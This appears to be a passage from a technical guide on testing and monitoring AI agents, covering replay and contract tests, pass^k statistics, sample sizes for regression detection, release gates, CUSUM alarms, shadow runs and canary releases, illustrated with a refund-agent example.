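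In all six incidents, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on both the guarded code and code with harmless changes. Recording added 23 microseconds per crossing, or 0.008% of an assumed 300-millisecond model call. Full replay made no model calls and gave identical results in 20 repetitions.

The study simulated the model boundaries with a fixed program, so it is unsurprising that all 20 repetitions were identical. Full replay of a real agent should be just as stable where developers have marked every boundary, because the recorded outputs can't change. But the study gives no evidence on how cut-point tests behave when a real model runs live after the cut.

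Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the guarded tools, such as replacing ">" with "≥". The cut-point tests caught 51 of them. Of the rest, 110 did not change the result for the recorded input, and 31 changed only details the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label. None of the uncaught changes let the recorded unsafe action through, but they might still matter for other inputs, so it is worth recording more than one failure of each kind.

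A comparison test that served every boundary from the record caught none of the 192 because it never ran the tool. An ordinary unit test that called the tool with the recorded arguments would be a fairer comparison, and it would probably have caught the same changes on incidents this simple. Cut-point replay should be more useful where a repair affects several later steps, but these six incidents are too short to show that. Chronicle also can't yet handle parallel tool calls or re-raise a recorded exception, so it can't replay a timeout from the record.

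### The half refund as a replay test

The shop wants to test the refund agent's repaired wrapper around `get_order`, so the recording boundary has to sit between the tool and the wrapper. If it sat after the wrapper, the replay would return the old wrapper's output and the repaired code would never run.

The test serves the truncated response from the record and runs the new wrapper live. In invented code:

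```
page_1 = record["get_order", 1].output   # item_count: 4, prices: 20, 40
result = wrapper(page_1, fetch_more = test_orders)

pass if result.prices == [20, 40, 25, 35]
     or (result.is_error and result.stated == 4 and result.received == 2)
```

The wrapper can pass the test by fetching the missing items or by reporting the mismatch. The developers should run the test on the old wrapper and a few other versions before relying on it.

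| Version of the wrapper | What it passes to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Two items and no warning | Fail |
| Fetches the rest | All four items | Pass |
| Reports the mismatch | An error giving both numbers | Pass |
| Reports it in different words | An error giving both numbers | Pass |
| Changes `item_count` to 2 | Two items and a count that agrees | Fail |

The fourth version passes because the test compares only the numbers, not the sentence around them. The fifth is a bad repair that removes the evidence of the fault.

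This test doesn't run the model, so the shop can easily run it after every code change. But it doesn't show how the agent will respond to the error message. To test that, the shop can let the run continue with the live model and require that no $60 refund follows. Chawla and Koul advise pointing any destructive live tool at a sandbox, a separate copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. Without a sandbox, the test could issue a real refund.

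### Calls that the record does not contain

A wrapper that fetches the missing items has to call `get_order` a second time, but the record contains only one call. If the developer told Chronicle to serve all `get_order` calls from the record, the replay would stop with an error at the second call, even though the wrapper was right to make it. The developer can avoid this by serving `get_order[1]` from the record and running `get_order[2]` live against a test copy of the order.

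By default, replay tools usually stop when a call has no recorded response. VCR.py raises an error for any new request once a recording exists. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that stops in this case and also when the new code leaves a recorded response unused, which may mean that the code skipped a check. A stopped replay isn't evidence that the new code is wrong, so the team should report it separately from a failed test. Someone then has to decide whether to repair the code or update the recording.

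Other systems let the new call go ahead. One VCR.py setting sends it to the real service and records the response. NovaFabric requires the operator's permission, with separate permissions for reading data, changing data, and causing side effects outside the system. In the refund test, a live request for the second page of a test order is harmless, but a live call to `issue_refund` could pay a real customer.

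Some benchmarks use a model to answer calls that have no exact match in the recordings. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) adapts a recorded response if the new call differs only in a minor detail, such as asking for CSV instead of JSON, and otherwise returns an error. During evaluation, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) goes further and has a model invent a plausible response based on similar recorded calls. It logs these invented responses separately so that researchers can replace them with real data later.

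Invented responses may be tolerable in a travel-planning benchmark, where many misses come from small differences in how the agent writes a city's name. They would ruin the refund test, because the model could make up any two prices for the missing items, and the order would then be wrong even though the wrapper had fetched it correctly.

### What each kind of test can reach

Replay is one of several ways to keep a failure from returning, and each covers different layers.

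| Test | What runs live | Layers it can test | What it could miss in the refund workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Code between the boundaries | Harness | A new fault in `get_order` |
| Cut-point replay | The chosen calls and the code between boundaries | Harness, plus any tool or model that runs live | A change in a service whose responses come from the record |
| Contract test | One tool or its wrapper | Tool, or that part of the harness | What the model does with the response |
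| Assertion about tool use | The agent | Model and harness together | Wrong data from a correctly chosen tool |
| Sandbox run | The whole workflow | Model, harness, tools and a copy of the environment | A missing count check, if `get_order` works |

None of these tests the grader, which needs its own deliberately wrong runs, as in *CoworkerBench*.

**Contract tests** check that a tool does what other software relies on it to do. For `get_order`, the number of items returned should equal `item_count`. The test has to call the real tool, because a check of its written description could miss the fault. *ToolContractGate* (2026) compares each request with an approved description of the tool and can detect an obsolete version or a missing field. It can't detect a change in a service's behavior when the description stays the same, as happened with `get_order`. The test order must also have enough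 items to fill more than one page, since a two-item order would pass even with the fault.

A contract test can also cover the wrapper. In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) passed 18 fixed tool results through four agent frameworks and compared the output with what another program might need. The output didn't meet that need in 13 cases, across three of the frameworks. The tests required no model calls. Sometimes data that the tool had sent in a separate field survived only as text, which works for a program that parses the text but not for one that reads the field. Patodiya therefore recommends keeping the original response, naming the exact interface and asserting what the receiving program needs there.

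Developers probably need more tests of this kind. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular open-source agents and found that their tests ran an average of only 44% of the lines that handle model output, with a range of 5% to 93%. When the researchers planted small faults in that code, the tests caught about a third. Better tests are hard to write because each one has to reproduce the data and internal state that the harness expects at the point being tested. A recorded failure supplies a realistic example of both.

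**Assertions about tool use** test the agent's choices. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) gives the example of asking a Google agent about the weather and requiring it to call web search. A refund version could give the agent the wrapper's mismatch error and require that it not call `issue_refund` until it has all four prices. Mullen and Gunderman reserve strict assertions for simple tasks with one right action, which avoids most of the dispute over grading the agent's steps. Because the model runs live and its behavior varies, they track pass rates over batches instead of blocking a code change after one failed run.

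**Sandbox runs** come closest to real use, but they need the data that existed when the task began, and a trace usually contains only what the agent looked at. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the starting files and software from real coding sessions, then repeated the recorded tool calls to see whether the results matched. A model rated the match at 0.92 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 82.6% of the rebuilt workspaces were acceptable, which is a strong result for reconstruction but still leaves about one in six unacceptable. The refund shop can avoid most of this rebuilding by saving a copy of the order records as soon as someone reports a failure.

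*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) arranges tests as a pyramid: many quick tests of single components, fewer tests of components working together with a simulated model, and a few complete runs. Each level starts only after the level below has passed. For the shop, this would mean running contract and replay tests after every code change and doing live runs only for proposed releases.

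### Building and maintaining the suite

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. The bug tracker and support queue are good places to find these failures, and the ones that hurt users most should come first. Two experts judging a task independently should reach the same verdict. Each task also needs a reference solution that passes every grader. If a strong model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is probably broken.

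The suite should include cases where the agent should not act. While building tests for web search, Anthropic found that it needed both questions the model should look up and questions it should answer from memory. Testing only questions that require a search could produce an agent that searches for almost everything. A small refund suite might contain these cases.

| Case | Correct behavior |
|---|---|
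| Four items stated, two listed | Fetch the others or report the mismatch, and don't pay $60 |
| Two items stated, two listed | Refund both |
| Refund already paid | Don't pay again |
| Return after the deadline | Refuse and give the reason |
| Customer only asks how refunds work | Answer without paying anything |

With only the first case, a harness that rejected every order would get a perfect score.

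Tasks that are too hard for the agent at first can be used to measure its progress. Once the agent passes one reliably, Anthropic moves it into the regression suite, where the pass rate should stay close to 100%. The team then needs new tasks to measure further improvement. Shi and colleagues designed their process to draw them from recent traffic, and their first set of 129 tasks came from 20,000 sessions recorded in June and July 2026.

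Every trial has to start from the same clean state. If the agent issues a $60 refund in one trial and the record stays in the test database, the agent may find it in the next trial and correctly refuse to issue another, but the test will count that as a failure. Resetting the database isn't always enough, because trials that share a server can fail together when the server runs out of memory.

Recordings may contain personal data, and a test stored with the code may end up on every developer's computer. Temporal warns teams to remove personal data from recorded histories or not to use them in such tests.

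Tests also become outdated. Suppose the developers move the refund rules into the system prompt, so the agent no longer needs to call `get_policy` and stops doing so. An old test that requires the call will fail correct refunds. The team should rewrite the test to check that the payment follows the rules, or retire it if another test already checks this. A person should read the failing traces first, because the test would also fail if the agent skipped `get_policy` for no good reason.

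A replay test can become outdated while still passing. If `get_order` renames `item_count` to `total_items` and the wrapper accepts both names, the old recording will keep testing a response the tool no longer sends. The developers can make a new recording by requesting the same order and deleting two items from the response, a simple form of fault injection. After a model upgrade, recorded outputs from the old model can still test the harness, but developers need to run the new model live to see how it handles the mismatch.

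## Telling a real regression from random variation

Before releasing a repaired agent, the shop runs the old and new versions on its saved tests and compares how often each succeeds. Some difference will appear even if nothing important has changed, because an agent varies from run to run. In Kraishan's fault experiments, two clean runs of the same task fully matched only 63% of the time. Whether the difference reflects a real change depends on its size, the number of runs and the choice of tasks. Grading errors add to the uncertainty and need their own correction.

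### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$
\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k
$$

With one attempt, both equal the plain success rate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reporting only this rate, often from a single run.

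Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of three successes in a row (pass^3) is $0.75^3$, or about 42%, while its chance of at least one success in three attempts (pass@3) is over 98%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several patches and keep one that works, but not an agent issuing refunds, because a correct third payment doesn't undo two wrong ones. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where consistency matters.

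For a set of tasks, the team has to compute pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at one task and 50% at another. Its average success rate is 70%, and $0.7^3$ is 34%, but the correct figure is

$$
\frac{0.9^3+0.5^3}{2}=\frac{0.729+0.125}{2}\approx 43\%
$$

The 34% would be right if each of the three attempts were at a new, randomly chosen task, but pass^k measures success across repeated attempts at the same task.

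In practice the true rates are unknown. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the usual estimate of pass^k for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. Nine successes in ten runs give a pass^3 of 84/120, or 70%, whereas cubing the observed 90% gives 73%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that cubing the observed rate overestimates pass^3 on average, because chance variation in that rate raises the cube more than it lowers it.

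Even on simple questions, current models are clearly less likely to succeed every time than to succeed once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. With four attempts at each question, they got all 16 attempts right for an average of 86% of the families.

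GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 tries at a question to be correct. If it had been equally likely to fail any question, the second score would have been only about 70% ($0.978^{16}$). It scored higher because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model never got right, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes.

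The choice of measure also affects which regressions a team can detect. When researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its single-try score fell from 95.6% to 90.9% and its consistent score from 80.5% to 63.1%. Its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts stayed at 100%, so a release gate that used only that measure would have missed the change.

The percentages themselves don't apply to agents, because the questions involve no tools and the researchers kept only those that at least one model had already failed.

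### How many runs a comparison needs

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, imagines a support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right department on Monday. By Wednesday the model's provider has silently updated it, and the rate is 71%. To detect a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each version needs about this many independent runs:

$$
n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
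$$

Here α is the significance level, the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The power, 1 − β, is the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. The *z* values come from the normal distribution. For 5% significance and 80% power they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the squared sum is 7.85. For the ticket agent,

$$
n=\frac{7.85\times(0.0651+0.2059)}{0.22^2}\approx 44
$$

| Old success rate | New success rate | Runs per version |
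|---|---|---|
| 93% | 71% | 44 |
| 90% | 80% | about 200 |
| 90% | 85% | about 680 |
| 90% | 87% | about 1,770 |
| 99% | 96% | about 420 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. A three-point drop, similar to one Anthropic found in Claude Code, takes about 3,540 runs across both versions to detect if the old version succeeds 90% of the time. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so those runs would cost about $18,000 to $53,000.

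Detecting the same three-point drop takes a quarter as many runs if the old rate is 99%, because results vary less when nearly every run succeeds. This is a reason to keep a regression suite's pass rate close to 100%. A team that cares only about drops can also use a one-sided test, which needs about a fifth fewer runs.

### Running both versions on the same tasks

Pairing the versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number further, because a hard task tends to lower both scores and an easy one to raise both. Here are invented results for 436 different returns, with each version run once per return.

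| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 375 | 17 |
| Old version fails | 5 | 39 |

The old version passed 90% of the tasks and the new one 87%. If the shop treated these as two unrelated samples, the p-value would be 0.20, meaning equally good versions would differ by at least this much about one time in five.

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 22 tasks where the two versions' results differ. If the versions were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to favor one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would have a probability of 1.7%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts this test to check whether compressing a model has damaged it.

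For a paired comparison, the number of tasks needed is about

$$
N=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2 f}{d^2}
$$

where *f* is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree and *d* is the drop in the success rate. With 5% disagreement and a three-point drop, the shop needs 436 tasks instead of 1,770. If the two versions' results on each task were unrelated, they would disagree on about 20% of tasks and pairing would save nothing.

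Pairing may not save that many tasks, because an agent's result on the same task can change from run to run. When Kübler and colleagues reran a model on exam-style questions, or changed only the hardware or serving software, 1.3% to 2.8% of the scores changed. On Liu and Han's hard coding tasks, rerunning the same agent changed a median of 13% of outcomes. At that rate, detecting a three-percentage-point drop in pass rate takes about 1,130 tasks. Running each task several times and comparing the two versions' pass rates reduces the noise.

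Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions whose scores are unlikely to change, which nearly halved one large test while keeping most of the useful questions. This makes sense for compressed models, where small errors mostly affect borderline questions. Dropping stable cases would be risky for the refund agent, because a new fault in `get_order` could break a four-item return that had always passed.

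### Repeated runs are not new tasks

The shop can't make up for a shortage of tasks by running one order 1,770 times. That would measure very precisely how the agent handles that order, but say little about any other. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average success rate over *M* randomly chosen tasks with *N* runs each:

$$
\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\tau^2+\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]/N}{M}
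$$

Each task has a true success rate ρ, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of those rates between tasks. Both this variance and the randomness of individual runs contribute to the variance of the measured average success rate. More runs per task reduce only the contribution from individual runs, while more tasks reduce both contributions.

In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value. Even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would have left the correct standard error at about 7 points.

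This limit applies only to conclusions about tasks outside the set. If the shop only wants to know whether the agent has got worse at these 20 tests, repeated runs are good evidence, and more runs reduce the error as far as the budget allows. The runs must still be independent, and they aren't if they share cached model responses or an overloaded server.

### Verdicts and early stopping in AgentAssay

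AgentAssay, an open-source testing tool released in March 2026, tries to make these comparisons affordable. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true success rate and compares it with a required rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and a person decides whether to release the agent. For example, if the requirement is 85% and an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs, but the agent passes after 200.

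The tool fails a new version only if its score is lower than the old version's by a statistically significant amount and by at least a chosen minimum, such as 10 points. Bhardwaj claims that with a 10-point minimum and enough runs, this rule detects a true 10-point drop 90% of the time. That can't be right, because when the true drop is exactly 10 points, the observed drop will be smaller than that about half the time, however many runs there are. A team that wants to catch 10-point drops reliably has to set a lower minimum.

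AgentAssay can also stop a test early, using a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose a team wants to know whether an agent succeeds 90% of the time or only 80%. The tool keeps a running total. Each success adds $\ln(0.8/0.9)$, or −0.12, and each failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1)$, or 0.69. The agent fails the test if the total reaches 2.89 and passes if it reaches −2.25. The test can therefore end after five runs if all of them fail, or after 20 if all succeed. These limits keep the chance of wrongly failing a 90% agent to about 5%, and of wrongly passing an 80% agent to about 10%.

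Bhardwaj reports that this test needs an average of 52 runs for the 90% agent and 34 for the 80% agent, compared with 109 for a fixed-length test. The paper's formula gives about 54 in both cases. A fixed-length test of the same question needs about 100 runs, so stopping early saves roughly half.

However, this test compares one version with a fixed requirement rather than comparing two versions. If the shop uses the old version's measured rate as the requirement, any error in that measurement becomes an error in the requirement. For example, 41 successes in 44 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 82% to 98%.

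### Comparing behavior instead of results

AgentAssay also checks for changes in how an agent works. It converts each trace into 14 numbers, which Bhardwaj calls a behavioral fingerprint, including measures of tool use, step count, output length, errors and cost. It then uses a statistical test, Hotelling's $T^2$, to check whether the average fingerprint differs between versions.

This could reveal a change before any task fails, but it would probably miss the half refund because the sequence of calls looks normal. A repaired agent that fetches the second page makes an extra call, so the test might flag the repair instead. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to read some traces, but not to block a release.

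Bhardwaj's experiments covered 7,605 runs with five models in three scenarios and cost $227. Every run in the main comparison passed, so there was no drop in the success rate for pass/fail testing to find. Its detection rate of 0% was therefore correct. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected 86% of behavioral changes, but doesn't describe any deliberate change to the agents. If the two sets of traces came from identical agents, the 86% would be a false-alarm rate. Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with deliberate regressions when the paper came out.

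The claimed 78% reduction in runs is also hard to rely on. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, but the agent never failed, so the running total followed the same path every time. The test would usually need more runs for an agent that sometimes fails.

Bhardwaj also claims 100% savings from analyzing stored traces without running the agent. That analysis can show whether old runs broke a rule, but not whether a new version has regressed, because the new version has no traces yet. Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that testing a new version requires new runs.

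In another example, checking 50 scenarios costs $11.10 instead of $750. Part of the saving comes from running most of the live tests on a cheaper model, which might not have the fault the team is looking for.

### How release gates go wrong

If a gate checks 20 independent metrics at the 5% level and nothing has changed, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. AgentAssay uses Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit, and only the differences before that point count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% at most. The team should also decide in advance which metrics can block a release, or it may cite whichever ones improved.

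**Stopping when the result looks good.** If a gate requires nine successes in ten runs, an agent with a true success rate of 71% has a 17% chance of passing. If the team allows up to three attempts, the chance rises to 42%. Repeated checks can also cause false alarms. A team that tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of reporting a difference that isn't there. Wald's method allows for repeated checks if the team sets the limits before the first run.

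Averaging over workflows makes a regression in one of them harder to detect. Suppose an agent handles ten equally common workflows, each with a 90% success rate, and a new version lowers one of them to 60%. The overall average falls to 87%, and detecting that change takes about 1,770 runs per version. Testing each workflow separately takes 49 runs per workflow, or 490 per version, even with a stricter significance level to allow for the ten tests.

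Kübler and colleagues offer a test that finds the group of tasks with the largest drop relative to its noise, then compares that drop with the largest drops in simulations where nothing has changed. In their simulations, this test worked best when only one group got worse, while pooling all the tasks worked best when the damage was spread evenly. A gate can use both tests if it corrects for multiple comparisons.

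An average success rate can rise while the rates on individual tasks fall. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on five business scenarios from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 tasks. The average rose in all five scenarios, but the observed rate fell on 16 to 30 tasks in each, or 126 in total. Some of those drops must be noise, but 164 tasks had individually significant changes in one direction or the other, when chance alone would produce about 25.

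### Setting a margin for acceptable loss

An agent's success rate may have dropped even if a test finds no significant difference. Suppose the old refund agent succeeds in 180 of 200 runs and the new one in 174 of 200. The difference isn't significant (p is about 0.35), but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 3. A release gate that blocks only significant drops also gives teams a reason to run small tests, since with ten runs per version even a serious regression will often go undetected.

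It is better to choose the largest acceptable loss before testing, and release the new version only if the data rule out anything worse. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If the largest acceptable loss is 3 percentage points, the shop's result is inconclusive, because a 9-point loss is still possible. If both versions really succeed 90% of the time, the shop needs about 1,570 runs of each for the new version to have an 80% chance of passing. With a 5-point limit, it would need about 565 of each.

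Results from Kübler and colleagues show how a margin can change the decision. They tested two faster, lower-precision versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed drop, in points | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Standard error | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Significant at 5% | No | Yes |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Acceptable with a margin of 1 point | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable with a margin of 0.25 points | No | No |

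A gate based on significance alone would release A and block B. With either margin, the two versions get the same decision.

The right margin depends on how much harm a failure does. The shop might accept a few more clumsy emails in exchange for a faster agent, but not more wrong payments. Since no number of clean runs can rule out wrong payments, the shop should also keep the harness's `item_count` check and its replay test.

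## Watching live traffic and releasing changes gradually

The shop's saved tests contain only failures that somebody has already found. After release, the refund agent receives orders unlike any in those tests, and nobody has worked out the right refund in advance. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) treats live traffic as a benchmark because no stored trace fully matches it. The shop needs warning signs it can detect without knowing the right refund, and a way to release each change to only a few customers at first.

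### Signals that need no right answer

| Signal | Where to look first | Common false alarm | Would it reveal the half refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken invariant, such as fewer items than `item_count` | Tool or wrapper | An outdated rule | Yes |
| Tool errors | Depends on the type of error | A wrong file name that the agent then corrects | No, every call succeeded |
| Repeated calls | A failing tool, or a model that is stuck | Checking whether a slow job has finished | No |
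| Cost per run | Harness or model | Harder requests than usual | No |
| Cache misses | Harness | A user who took a long break | No |
| User corrections | No particular layer | A user who changed their mind | Only if the customer notices |
| Judged sample | Depends on the criterion | A mistake by the judge | Only if the judge compares the count with the list |

An invariant is a condition that should hold in every run, whatever the right answer is. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared two such rules with a statistical monitor trained on healthy runs to flag unusual ones. The first rule recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool responses. It caught 60% of the failures and flagged none of the 63 correct runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 correct runs. The second rule checked that the agent had made every required call, and the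 two rules together caught 96% of the failures.

Dubey had written the rules after looking at failures in those same runs, so a later test on 120 new runs is fairer. In that test, the first rule caught 54% of failures and the two together caught 93%, again with no false alarms. Both rules would still miss the half refund, so the shop has to add its own comparison with `item_count`.

Sorting tool errors by type makes them more useful. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding agent, does this. Cursor treats every unknown error as a bug in the harness and sends an alert when the rate of unknown errors for any tool passes a fixed limit. Known errors get labels such as `InvalidArguments`, for some of the model's mistakes, or `ProviderError`, for an outage at an outside service. These are harder to interpret, since a search may time out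 because the tool is slow or because the user has a very large codebase. Cursor therefore compares the rate of each known error with its usual level for that tool and model, because some models make more mistakes with a given tool than others.

A sudden drop in errors is also worth investigating. If a developer changes a wrapper so that it returns an empty list instead of an error, the error rate falls, but the agent starts working with data missing.

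Repeated calls and rising cost often both come from an agent that keeps trying something that can't work. In Dubey's tests, a limit on loops ended such runs after 10 steps instead of 30. That saved money but didn't complete the task, because every retry got the same broken response. Cost can also rise for good reasons, for example when the repaired refund agent fetches a second page.

Cursor gets two further signals from its users. One is the keep rate, the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's codebase after a fixed time. The other comes from a model that reads the user's next message. A user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, and one who pastes in an error report probably wasn't. Both signals depend on people noticing the fault. A customer who doesn't check the amount of a refund will look satisfied, so the shop should expect fewer complaints than half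 refunds.

A model judge can grade a random sample of runs, and the results can be corrected for its errors as described earlier. Dubey found that one such judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted data. The statistical monitor caught every case of corrupted data in the same test, although it did badly on similar faults elsewhere. Using both would catch more failures than adding a second judge that misses the same ones.

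### Cache misses

Each time an agent calls its model, most of the prompt repeats the previous one. To save money, providers store the work done on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. This is called prompt caching, and the hit rate is the share of the prompt, or sometimes of requests, for which stored work is reused. Changing one character near the start prevents reuse for everything after it, so an unexpected drop in the hit rate often means that the harness has changed or removed earlier material.

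Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) lists three mistakes that lowered the prompt cache hit rate: putting a detailed timestamp in the system prompt, ordering tool definitions randomly, and changing a tool's parameters. Anthropic runs alerts on this rate and treats a low rate as an incident.

Cache misses can be the only symptom of a fault. In July 2026, two releases of LiteLLM, software that relays requests to model providers, broke caching for some Claude Code sessions. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Incident Report*, say that affected customers' cache hit rate fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and their teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The agent's answers were as good as before, so grading them could not have revealed the problem.

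Some cache misses are harmless. The stored work expires after a while, so a user who returns from lunch may cause a miss. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* explains that a tool may also cause one by taking longer to respond than the cache lasts. The same guide describes a diagnostic that compares two consecutive requests and finds where their text first differs. If the texts are identical up to the new message, the cache probably just expired. If they differ in the middle of the old conversation, the harness is the first thing to check.

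### A detector for lasting changes

Any of these signals will vary from day to day. If the shop reacts to every bad day, it will waste time on noise, but if it waits for a very bad one, it may miss a smaller rise that lasts for weeks. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method that adds up small excesses until they are too large to ignore. It is known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum":

$$
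S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+x_t-k)
$$

Here $x_t$ is today's failure rate, $S_{t-1}$ is yesterday's total and $k$ is an allowance a little above the normal rate. The alarm goes off when $S$ exceeds a limit $h$. Good days bring the total down, but never below zero, so a long run of them can't hide a later fault.

Suppose 5% of refund runs normally fail a check, and the shop sets *k* at 7% and *h* at 10 percentage points. On Tuesday a change to a tool raises the rate to 12%.

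| Day | Failure rate | Rate minus *k* | *S* | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5% | −2 | 0 | No |
| Tuesday | 12% | +5 | 5 | No |
| Wednesday | 12% | +5 | 10 | No |
| Thursday | 12% | +5 | 15 | Yes |

The alarm goes off on the third bad day, because on the second the total only equals the limit. A smaller rise takes longer to detect; at 9%, the total grows by 2 points a day and passes the limit on the sixth day. A rise to 6% stays below *k*, so it may never set off the alarm except by chance.

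With a lower limit, the shop would find faults sooner but would also get more false alarms from chance failures. The next table assumes the shop checks 50 random runs a day and each run fails or succeeds independently of the others. The detection times assume a failure rate of exactly 12% or 9% every day.

| *h*, in points | Finds a jump to 12% on | Finds a rise to 9% on | Average time between false alarms |
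|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Day 2 | Day 3 | About 5 weeks |
| 10 | Day 3 | Day 6 | About 200 days |
| 15 | Day 4 | Day 8 | About 3 years |

The best limit depends on how much harm a day's delay does. The shop might accept a false alarm every five weeks to catch wrong payments sooner, but it could wait longer to detect clumsy emails. Checking 200 runs a day instead of 50 would halve the noise in the daily rate, so the shop could lower *h* without getting more false alarms.

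Separate detectors for each workflow find local faults sooner, but their false alarms add up. If ten independent detectors each raise one false alarm every 200 days, somebody will investigate a false alarm about every 20 days.

Real traffic is also less regular than assumed in the table. One outage can make many runs fail together, and the week after a holiday brings more difficult returns. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that measurements may depend on earlier ones, a possibility the simplest version of the method does not account for. A new judge model can also set off the alarm if it grades the same work more strictly.

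Detection settings that work for one model can fail badly on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes detection rules tuned on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to two other models. CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold detected 11 and 16 of the 18, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 conversations without drift.

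Dubey had a similar result with a monitor that applies CUSUM to steps within a single run. After Dubey moved it from a Qwen model to a Llama model, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance. Retraining on healthy Llama runs largely restored its ranking. So after changing models, a team should measure the normal rate again before trusting the alarm.

### Shadow runs

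Before releasing a new version, the shop can send it copies of real requests while the old version keeps serving customers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends these shadow deployments for high-risk uses, with people recording the new system's output but not acting on it.

A shadow agent can still take real actions. If the shop copies a return to a new refund agent and leaves `issue_refund` connected, it and the live agent will both pay the customer. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends connecting a shadow agent only to imitation or read-only tools. The harness should enforce this, because the agent might not follow a prompt instruction not to pay anyone. Giving the shadow agent credentials that can't make payments is safer still.

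Some teams design their payment tools to be idempotent, so repeating the same call has no further effect. This prevents duplicate payments from retries, but not necessarily from a shadow agent. If the old version requests a $60 refund and the new one requests $120, the payment system may treat them as separate refunds and pay $180.

Shadow runs also provide limited evidence. A simulated `issue_refund` always reports success unless someone programs it to fail. The customer never answers the shadow agent's questions, so once the two agents ask different things, the rest of the copied conversation no longer fits the shadow run. If both versions read the order through the same broken `get_order`, both may also arrive at the same wrong amount, $60, and comparing their outputs won't reveal the error.

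### Gradual release, soak periods and rollback

The next step, often called a canary release, is to let the new version serve a small share of real customers. In arc42's *Canary deployment*, a router sends perhaps 1% to 5% of requests to the new version, software compares its measurements with the old version's, and the share grows in stages if nothing gets worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests a share of 5% to 10% for prompt changes, 24 to 48 hours of monitoring, and an immediate return to the old version if users become less satisfied or more runs break the rules.

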